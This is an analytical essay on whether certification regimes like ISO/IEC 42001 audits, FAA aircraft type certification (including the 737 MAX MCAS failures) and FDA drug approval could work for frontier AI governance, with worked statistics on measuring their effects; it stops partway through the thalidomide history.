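# Certification and standards bodies for AI governance, with the evidence from aircraft, medicines and other high-risk industries

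## How certification works and how its effects are measured

Certification is a formal statement, by a body outside a firm, that the firm or one of its products meets written requirements. Aircraft makers and drug companies have been subject to versions of it for decades. Several governments, companies and researchers now want something similar for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California has audit laws, and in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) examines his plan.

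Rulebooks describe fairly well what someone would have to check before giving one of these developers a certificate for good governance. Whether certification makes the public safer is a causal question about firms that chose to apply, and for the worst AI accidents, the data needed to answer it may not exist for a very long time.

### The roles

People often confuse the several kinds of organisation involved in certification. A standards body writes the requirements. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but the phrase "ISO certified" is misleading because ISO issues no certificates and forbids the use of its logo in connection with them. A certifier, usually a company, audits a client against the standard and issues the certificate. An accreditor examines certifiers and recognises the competent ones. Accreditors themselves undergo on-site evaluations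 against another standard, as Larrimer describes in the trade press. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) oversaw this arrangement until its successor, Global ACI, took over.

Accreditation is optional for certifiers. ISO advises buyers to look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, so a firm can buy a certificate from a certifier whose competence nobody has examined.

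Only the regulator has the force of law. It can require a certificate before a product goes on sale, treat certificates as useful evidence, ignore them, or do the checking itself. If neither the law nor customers require a certificate, a firm that loses one suffers little beyond embarrassment.

Certification relies on a third-party audit, unlike a firm's audit of itself (first-party) or a customer's audit of a supplier (second-party). *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes third-party audits as the most credible because the auditor has "no stake in the outcome". This overstates the auditor's independence, since the client normally chooses and pays the certifier. Many of the rules for certifiers exist to limit the resulting conflict of interest.

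### One certificate from start to finish

When a developer applies for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, its certifier has to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of management systems in general, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI. NABCB, India's accreditor, repeats many of their clauses word for word in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist it uses on certifiers who want its recognition.

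Certification depends on requirements that an auditor can check. Some standards contain none. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, offers only guidance, so firms cannot be certified to it, according to a notice carried by ANSI (2010). In AI governance, an auditor can check whether a developer assesses the impact of its AI systems at planned intervals, but not whether it meets a standard that says only that "developers should act responsibly".

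The certifier reviews the application and can decline it, works out what expertise the audit team needs and signs a contract. In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors review the firm's documents and readiness. In the second, they look at what people actually do. For the impact-assessment requirement, they might read the procedure, compare the dates on a sample of assessments with the models' release dates and talk to whoever signed the assessments. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every member of the team to know something about AI. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously affect people back to the relevant part of the management system.

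Where practice falls short of a requirement, the auditors record a nonconformity. The developer has to find the cause and correct it, and the certifier judges whether the correction is adequate. To keep certifiers from auditing their own work, ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from recommending specific solutions to a client or selling it consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also cannot carry out the client's internal audits, and the clause expressly rules out relabelling these as "inspection" or "assessment". For past ties of this kind, ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises a gap of at least two years as a remedy.

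People other than the auditors then decide whether to grant the certificate. Training slides from IAS (2021), another accreditor, describe a three-year certification cycle, with surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third before the certificate expires. The certifier can also act between these audits. A sister standard for certifiers of information security, published by ISO (2024), has clauses on special audits, on suspending, withdrawing or narrowing the scope of a certificate, and on appeals. Withdrawal is the strongest action a certifier can take on its own, since it cannot fine the developer or take a model off the market.

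Yearly audits suit a factory that makes the same valve every year, but they suit an AI developer rather badly. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that a conclusion accurate on the day of the audit can mislead within days or weeks, because the models, the software around them and the users' behaviour keep changing. They want each finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

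### What the certificate covers

The standard vocabulary, quoted in IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), defines certification as applying to "products, processes, systems or persons". For safety, the most important distinction is between products and management systems. A product standard specifies what a thing must do or withstand. For example, a helmet must survive a fall from a stated height, which a laboratory can test by dropping it. A management-system standard specifies how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk, keeps records and corrects faults. ISO 9001 does this for quality, ISO 45001 for safety at work, and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

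So the imaginary developer's certificate would attest to how it runs its AI work, not to the safety of any particular model. The insurance rules reflect this limit. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to the client's turnover. Under a note to the clause, this covers damage resulting from the client's failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. A certificate also has a scope, which the certifier can widen or narrow, so readers should check whether it covers the whole company or a single product team.

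One reason not to write a product standard for the models is that nobody yet knows how to test against one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, that benchmarks saturate, and that a certificate for a moment in time fails for a system that changes between measurements. They recommend certifying processes and continuous monitoring instead. They are probably right about what is feasible, but the drawback is that processes are easier to certify than models precisely because they are further from the harm.

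An auditor can count inputs, processes and outcomes. Inputs are what a firm has, such as a director qualified in safety; processes are what it does, such as holding a safety review before each release; and outcomes are what happens to people, above all injuries and deaths. Audits of management systems deal mostly with inputs and processes. The deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also examine the models, but would still draw heavily on inputs and processes, through governance records and staff interviews. A review that delayed a dangerous release and one that lasted ten minutes can get the same tick on an auditor's checklist. Finding out whether a process improves outcomes therefore takes evidence beyond the certificate.

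### Selection and treatment

Comparing certified firms with uncertified ones can mislead, because firms choose whether to apply. If careful firms apply more often, certified firms will have fewer accidents even when the certificate does nothing. This pre-existing difference is called the selection effect, while the change that certification itself causes is called the treatment effect. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) found both effects among American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001.

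An invented example shows how to separate them. The figures are injuries per 100 workers per year, and the uncertified firms match the certified ones in industry and size.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified firms | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Matched uncertified firms | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Gap between the groups | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The estimated treatment effect is 0.5 fewer injuries, which is the fall of 1.0 at certified firms minus the fall of 0.5 at uncertified firms over the same years. If the certified firms would otherwise have improved by the same 0.5, they would have ended at 3.5 instead of 3.0, so certification cut injuries by about 14%. Comparing the two groups only in the final year would give a reduction of 1.5, or 33%, but 1.0 of that gap existed before any firm was certified. Tracking only the certified firms would also overstate the effect, at 1.0, because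 it would ignore the improvement that other firms made without a certificate.

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) describe it as arguably the most popular design for studies that don't randomise the treatment.

Selection can also hide a benefit. *ECON 730*, Sant'Anna's (2026) course at Emory University, gives a teaching example in which low-paid workers enrol in job training. Afterwards the trained workers earn 25.5 on average and the untrained 31, so the training appears to have lowered their wages by 5.5. It actually raised them by 4.5, because the trained workers earned 10 less to begin with. Difference-in-differences recovers the 4.5. Comparing certified with uncertified firms would likewise make a safety certificate look worse than it is if firms sought it after a run of accidents.

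All of this rests on one assumption, parallel trends: without certification, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Write $Y_1(0)$ and $Y_2(0)$ for a firm's injury rate before and after, in the world where it never gets a certificate. Then the assumption is

$$E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid \text{certified}] = E[Y_2(0) - Y_1(0) \mid \text{uncertified}].$$

The groups can start at different levels, as they do in the table, but the method assumes that they would have followed the same trend without certification. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) points out that this assumption can't be tested directly, because no one observes what the certified firms would have done without their certificates. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more believable but don't prove it.

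The parallel trends assumption can easily fail. For example, a new chief executive who cares about safety might replace the old machines and apply for a certificate in the same year. If the new machines alone would have brought injuries down to 3.0, the true effect of certification in the table is zero. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) shows that a researcher who assumes nothing about why firms applied can rely on parallel trends only if outcomes without certification would never change, apart from a shift common to all firms. Injury rates hardly ever meet that condition.

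Drift back towards the average can also bias the estimate. Suppose a fifth of the initial gap in the table would have closed without certification, because some of the certified firms had just had a lucky year. Without certification, they would then have ended at 3.7, and the true effect is 0.7, not 0.5. Ghanem and colleagues show that, in a linear version of the problem, this part of the error equals the rate of drift times the initial gap, here 0.2 × 1.0. The error is therefore smaller when the comparison firms start out close to the certified ones. Ghanem and colleagues tested their approach on an American job-training programme whose effect had been measured in a randomised experiment. Plain difference-in-differences gave an estimate far from the experimental result, and adjusting for the workers' characteristics reduced the error.

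Sant'Anna lists a second assumption, that nobody changes behaviour before the treatment begins. Firms seeking certificates almost inevitably break it, since they spend months preparing for the audit. If the baseline is measured during those months, it already includes some of the benefit, and the estimated effect is too small.

The estimated effect depends on whether the change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. The uncertified firms' fall from 5.0 to 4.5 is a drop of 0.5, or 10%. If the certified firms would also have fallen by 10% without certificates, they would have reached 3.6, which makes the effect 0.6 rather than 0.5. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) includes a checklist that recommends justifying this choice. For researchers who doubt parallel trends, it also recommends adjusting for other differences between the groups, plotting the earlier years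 and reporting how large a violation would overturn the result.

The average effect also depends on how the results are weighted. In Sant'Anna's main example, on the expansion of public health insurance in some American states, the estimated effect on deaths per 100,000 people is +0.1 if every county counts equally and −2.6 if counties are weighted by population. Neither figure is statistically significant. Similarly, a certificate that helps many small firms but has no effect at the largest ones could look very effective if every firm counts equally, but ineffective if firms are weighted by the number of people they affect.

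### Disasters that have not happened

Unlike workplace injuries, the accidents that people fear most from frontier AI are not common enough to count, so a record with no accidents is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressing surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from keyhole operations, which were new at the time. If an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is above 30.

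If the chance of a disaster in each trial is $p$, the chance of no disasters in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still leaves a 5% chance of no disasters solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, $p \approx 3/n$.

If 20 certified developers operated for five years without a disaster, that would make 100 developer-years, and the upper bound on each developer's risk would be about 3% a year. At 3% each, the chance that at least one of the 20 has a disaster the next year is 46%, so the five-year record could not rule out a risk that high.

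The bound is a worst case, not a forecast. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest $2/(5n)$ as a better single estimate, which here comes to 0.4% a year. But the rule requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes, and AI development meets neither condition. Developers borrow one another's methods, so they may share the same flaws, and each year's models can do things that the previous year's could not. A hundred developer-years may therefore contain far less information than a hundred operations.

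Comparing certified with uncertified developers is harder still. If the 20 developers were split into two groups of ten and neither group had a disaster in five years, the upper bound on annual risk would be 6% for both, so the data would not distinguish them. Showing that the annual risk is below 0.1% would take 3,000 developer-years without a disaster, or 150 years for 20 developers.

Evaluators therefore use events that happen more often, such as injuries, near misses and defects. This works to the extent that the frequent events share causes with the rare disasters, and often they don't. For example, a chemical plant can halve its ankle sprains without inspecting a valve whose failure would cause an explosion.

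## Aircraft approval and the Boeing 737 MAX

People who want certification for AI often point to aviation, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has modelled a proposal on it. The central document in aviation is the type certificate, a government's approval of an aircraft model's design. Unlike a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a type certificate is compulsory, is issued by a regulator and is based on a product standard. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates.

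### From application to airline service

A manufacturer with a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. Most come from Part 25 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR). The FAA writes Part 25 with advice from working groups that include manufacturers. If the design has a new kind of feature that existing rules don't cover, the agency can issue a special condition, a rule for that design alone.

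The regulator and the manufacturer then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule. Certification plans record these choices, and issue papers deal with unusual or contested points. Some rules require physical tests, such as loading a wing to one and a half times the greatest force expected in service or deliberately stalling the aircraft in flight. For rare failures, manufacturers mostly use analysis, because these failures happen too seldom to wait for them in tests.

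When the FAA finds that the design complies, it issues the type certificate. The factory needs a separate production approval, which covers its ability to build aircraft to that design, and every aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. An accident in January 2024 showed the difference between approving a design and building it correctly. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The approved design had bolts to hold the panel in place, but the aircraft had left the factory without them.

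The stage after delivery is called continued airworthiness. Airlines follow maintenance instructions and report defects, and the FAA can issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or stop flying. The manufacturer pays for its tests and for the employees who check compliance on the FAA's behalf, while the public pays for the FAA.

Regulators rarely assess an aircraft as an entirely new design. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX, which it approved in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative. The MAX was approved under an amended type certificate, a process that concentrates on what has changed and what the changes affect, and lets the rest of the design meet older rules. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure staff, 2020) argues that a fresh application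 might have exposed dangerous interactions between new and old systems. A special committee that advised the Secretary of Transportation had asked a wide range of stakeholders about this, and reported that every expert rejected the idea. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect". Nobody can repeat the certification to test either view, but the special committee also wanted reviewers to consider the combined effect of many changes on the crew, and so conceded a good part of the criticism.

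### One in a billion

Section 25.1309 of the regulations ties the allowed probability of a failure to the severity of its effects. In the older wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces, any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing had to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines an extremely improbable failure as one that is not expected to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of the type. An "extremely remote" failure may happen a few times in the life of that fleet.

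The numbers come from guidance. The FAA's current circular on the rule, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how to analyse each class of failure and calculate an average probability per flight hour. The usual scheme, with the matching software levels, is as follows.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A |
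| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No strict limit | D |
| None | No effect on safety | No limit | E |

The FAA's circular bases the figure of one in a billion on a rough calculation, according to the encyclopedia entry *AC 25.1309-1*. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one serious accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed, more or less arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$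 per flight hour.

No test could confirm a failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 342. After a significant design change, testing would have to start again. Even American airlines' recent record of 90 million flights in about a decade comes to 180 million hours if the average flight lasts two hours, or 6% of what the test requires.

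Engineers get around this for hardware by combining failure rates they can measure. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and so does an independent backup. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the rate the target allows. But if a failed backup can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the main sensor fails. The pair then fails about once in 20 million hours, fifty times the rate the target allows.

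Manufacturers put such calculations into a system safety assessment, a structured search for the risks in a design. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that revises section 25.1309, the FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure combined with a second failure could be catastrophic. The new rule limits that risk. An advisory group finished its recommendations in May 2010, but European regulators did not adopt them until January 2020, and the FAA did not follow until August 2024.

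### What a software level means

The failure-probability calculations used for sensors do not work for software, because code does not wear out at a measurable rate. A mistake in the code is also present in every copy, so two computers running the same program can fail together. For software, aviation uses DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that the FAA accepts as a means of compliance. It sets requirements for how developers specify, write and check a program, with more work required for more critical software.

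According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), developers at level A must trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and tests, and trace every piece of code back to the requirements. Code that cannot be traced to a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. The evidence must pass review by someone other than its author.

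Testing also gets stricter. Suppose a program lowers an aircraft's nose if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the wing meets the air at a steep angle. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and one test with all three conditions true may be enough. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. That takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. None of the four would reveal a broken angle sensor unless the program was required to check for one.

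A level A program therefore comes with extensive evidence about how it was built, but not with a measured failure rate of one in a billion. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) treats aviation as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical thresholds. That is fair for much of the hardware, but in software the threshold determines how much work the developers must do, and nobody measures whether the finished program meets it.

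Levy and Perl also write that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the standard. This claim is defensible only if "software failure" excludes programs that carry out bad requirements, such as the one that caused two 737 MAX crashes.

### Checking on the regulator's behalf

The FAA has too few people to check everything itself, so the law lets it authorise manufacturers' employees to do some of the checking. Regulators in other countries also delegate, because the engineers who understand a new design best usually work for the company that made it. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it authorise a company instead, and experienced companies choose which employees do the checking.

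The House committee reports that Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, so there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer. The representatives dealt with the agency through Boeing's managers and advisers, partly to limit the number of queries it received. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check "is no longer there".

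By the committee's count, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification items (32%) to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The popular claim that Boeing did more than 90% of the certification itself is a little higher than this, and probably comes from industry totals. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

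The 87% figure is less exact than it looks. The committee's report calls the items "tasks" in one place and "certification plans" in another, and a joint review by several countries' aviation authorities put the initial share of delegated plans at about 40%. Any such figure also counts a plan for cabin fittings the same as one for flight controls, so the share matters less than which items the FAA delegated and when.

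### How MCAS got through

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one per flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

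Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 after MCAS had activated more than 20 times. All 189 people on board died. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew, and a diver died during the recovery work. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than every other aviation authority.

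The problems began with the hazard rating. Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise and correct an unwanted activation quickly, and its documents put their typical reaction time at about four seconds. Boeing did not rate the failure as severe enough to need a second sensor. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, reported that Boeing rated it "major" in normal flight, which allows about one failure in 100,000 hours.

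In November 2012, however, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have required the failure to be 10,000 times rarer. The committee also quotes an FAA circular on smaller aircraft, which advises that no single component failure should be able to cause a catastrophe. DO-178C could not have corrected the rating, because the rating determines how strictly the standard applies.

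Boeing recorded the ten-second test in an internal document that it updated six times between 2015 and 2018. Several authorised representatives knew about it but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to.

The agency knew that MCAS existed. But in June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system, because presenting it as new might mean "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing replied to the committee that its team had decided to keep using the name MCAS, but the same record shows that this applied inside the company.

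The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move it by 2.5 degrees. That same morning, the chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

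Boeing says that it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in test flights, but the joint review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the change. Different groups at the FAA each had part of the information. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The joint reviewers believed that FAA engineers with the full details would have demanded an issue paper on MCAS, and that it would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

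The FAA had also kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated final approval to Boeing. It certified the aircraft two months later.

Boeing's engineers came close to finding the flaw. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activations, the same engineer asked for a review. The people at the review meeting saw "no real requirement violation" and did not think a faulty sensor called for a redesign, and nobody passed the concern to the FAA.

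After the first crash, an FAA team reviewed the certification of MCAS and, in a draft report, noted gaps in what Boeing had provided but identified no breach of the rules. The committee concludes that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulatory system is fundamentally flawed. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is often harsh. But the joint review and the inspector general also found that the FAA had received incomplete and fragmented information about MCAS.

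Surveys suggest that pressure on staff was part of the problem, but they are weaker evidence than people usually assume. In November 2016, more than 520 members of Boeing's delegated unit answered an internal questionnaire; 39% reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee sometimes attributes the 39% to Boeing's representatives in general, but about two thirds of them did not answer. The survey therefore shows only that roughly 200 people, or at least 13% of the representatives, felt undue pressure.

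Boeing's chief executive chose to stress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. An auditor who checked only whether staff knew the procedure would have reached a favorable conclusion.

In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents who worked on aircraft certification thought that external pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and they did so after the two MAX crashes, so this view may have been less common among staff when the FAA approved the MAX.

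### The repairs

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, which covers results like the undisclosed simulator result. The FAA approves the individual members of a company's delegated unit, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with their work.

The Act also created an expert panel on safety culture, which reported in February 2024, more than three years after the law passed. The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of its workforce. Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit to make retaliation harder, but the panel thought managers still had opportunities to retaliate, despite the Act's legal protection.

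In April 2024 the FAA extended its rule on safety management systems to companies that both design and build aircraft, according to *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS* (2024), a summary by the Aircraft Electronics Association, a trade body. The rule is a management-system standard for safety, under which companies must look for hazards, assess the risks, act on them and check that the action worked. Each company must also name an accountable executive, who controls its operations and answers for the system. Compliance dates run into 2027, so in 2026 it is too early to judge the rule's effect.

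Boeing's history gives some reason for caution about relying on safety management systems. In a settlement with the FAA that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed to introduce such a system, among other measures. Three months later, its leaders approved the more powerful version of MCAS. The agreement did not prevent that mistake, but a new management system needs years to change how people work, so this was a weak test.

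The FAA has also taken back some of the work it had delegated to Boeing. Its own inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX in 2019 and for each of the larger 787s in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates, with Boeing and the inspectors alternating weeks. Earlier that year it had renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. Boeing entered 2026 under closer supervision than before the crashes, but it kept most of its delegated role.

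The FAA's circular on section 25.1309 now also explains how manufacturers should justify their assumptions, data sources and methods. The accident investigators had recommended such guidance in 2014, after battery fires on the 787. If it had been in place by 2016, reviewers would have had good reason to ask where the four-second assumption came from.

### Did the standards make flying safer?

Flying in the United States became far safer under this system. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% over the 20 years to 2018, according to an FAA fact sheet quoted by the House committee. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. This period of few deaths ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

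These figures cover only American airlines, whereas a type certificate applies to aircraft all over the world. In May 2019 the acting head of the FAA told foreign regulators that there had been one fatality in 90 million flights. That figure excluded both MAX crashes because they had happened to foreign airlines. A statistic for judging certification would have to include accidents wherever the aircraft fly.

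Showing that certification made flying safer would also require a comparison group. Every modern airliner has a type certificate, so there are no uncertified ones to compare, and over the same decades airlines got better engines, simulators, weather forecasts and collision warnings. Standards forced airlines to adopt some of these and had little to do with others. The requirements for redundancy and testing probably contributed to safety, but the long-run trend can't show how much. The committee also suspects that the good safety record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

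Airlines are a more promising subject because some have a safety certificate and others don't. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), which examines how an airline organises its flying, maintenance, training and safety management. Airlines that pass go on a public registry and must renew their registration regularly. In IATA's annual safety reports, airlines on the registry generally have a lower accident rate than airlines off it.

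Selection could explain much of that gap. IATA requires its members to be on the registry, so the registry includes most of the large international carriers, which tend to fly newer aircraft between well-equipped airports under competent regulators. Many unregistered airlines are small operators with none of these advantages. An airline that expects to fail the audit has little reason to apply. A registered airline that doesn't renew drops off the registry, and its later accidents are counted in the unregistered group.

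IATA's comparison is useful to a traveller choosing between two unfamiliar airlines, but it is poor evidence that the audit prevents accidents. A difference-in-differences study would be better evidence, though hard to carry out. An airline with 100,000 flights a year and one accident per million flights has an accident about once a decade, so researchers would need data on many airlines over many years.

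### What does not carry over to neural networks

DO-178C assumes that people decided what each part of a program should do. In a neural network, training sets the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and there may be billions of them. A reviewer cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, or call it unnecessary because no requirement explains it. Zietsman quotes a European study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". The usual measures of test coverage also become meaningless, since a single input can execute nearly all of a network's code and reveal very little about how the network will handle the next input.

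Zietsman also stresses that many AI systems give different answers to the same question. This is probably the smaller problem, because engineers can make the answers repeatable by keeping the weights constant and switching off random sampling. There would still be no specification of what the network should do with inputs outside the tests.

Other parts of the aviation method still apply to AI. Engineers can rate the severity of a failure, control versions and have someone independent review the evidence. Zietsman points to DO-330, a companion standard for software development tools. If a tool's operating environment changes, its earlier approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. A frontier developer could face the same burden of proof whenever it changed a model.

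Zietsman would go further and require the written instructions that govern an AI system to define success, name the checks and state when they expire. These are sensible things to write down, but he is promoting his own framework for doing so, and a model can fail to follow even excellent instructions.

European aviation bodies are developing guidance and standards for the networks themselves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI, and EUROCAE, a standards body for aviation electronics, aims to finish a standard called ED-324 in December 2026. According to Zietsman, developers under the new approach are expected to define fully the conditions in which the network will operate, trace where its data and model came from, and put statistical bounds on its performance.

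Researchers first tried to go beyond statistics with formal verification, which proves that a program has a property for every possible input in a given range. One team used it to check a neural network for an airborne collision-avoidance system. But Levy and Perl explain that the method requires full access to the model and takes an impractical amount of computation beyond a few thousand neurons.

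In their alternative, a public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical tool, RoMA, then tests whether the network meets that limit. It makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the network is in its strongest wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to those scores. The tail of the curve gives the estimated probability of an error. On collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within one percentage point of the exact results and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

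An error of up to one point is acceptable if the limit is 5%, but useless if it is one in a billion. The extension of RoMA from single inputs to whole categories has the same problem. It averages the scores for a random sample of inputs and bounds the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which for 95% confidence and a margin of $\varepsilon$ requires

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

inputs. A margin of one percentage point takes about 18,000 inputs, while a margin of one in a billion takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$. RoMA can report much smaller probabilities for a single input, but only by trusting the shape of the curve far beyond the data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal distribution, and they give language models with random typing errors as an example. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks.

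Aircraft engineers can also avoid relying on a neural network alone by having a simple conventional program, certified to a high level, monitor its output and take over when the aircraft leaves safe limits. This works when engineers can write those limits down, such as a minimum height or distance from other aircraft. Nobody has yet written a comparable set of limits for a general-purpose AI model.

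## Medicine approval, factory inspection and ratings of quality management

People who call for "an FDA for AI" are usually thinking of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) power to keep a new medicine off the US market until the agency approves it. The FDA also inspects factories and looks for problems after a medicine goes on sale. These controls rely on different evidence and catch different faults. An inspection may find that a factory let bacteria into a batch two years after the clinical trial, but it won't reveal that a correctly made drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000.

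Factory inspection is most like an audit of how a company governs itself. Drug companies must give certain employees the power to stop a product. Since 2020, the FDA has also experimented with scoring how well factories manage quality.

### Two disasters and the laws that followed

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour and appearance but not the toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", a word reserved for solutions containing alcohol, when it contained none.

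The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, and gave the agency the authority to inspect factories. But a company could sell the drug if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. By late 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States had few cases, largely from tablets the company had given to doctors while it awaited approval.

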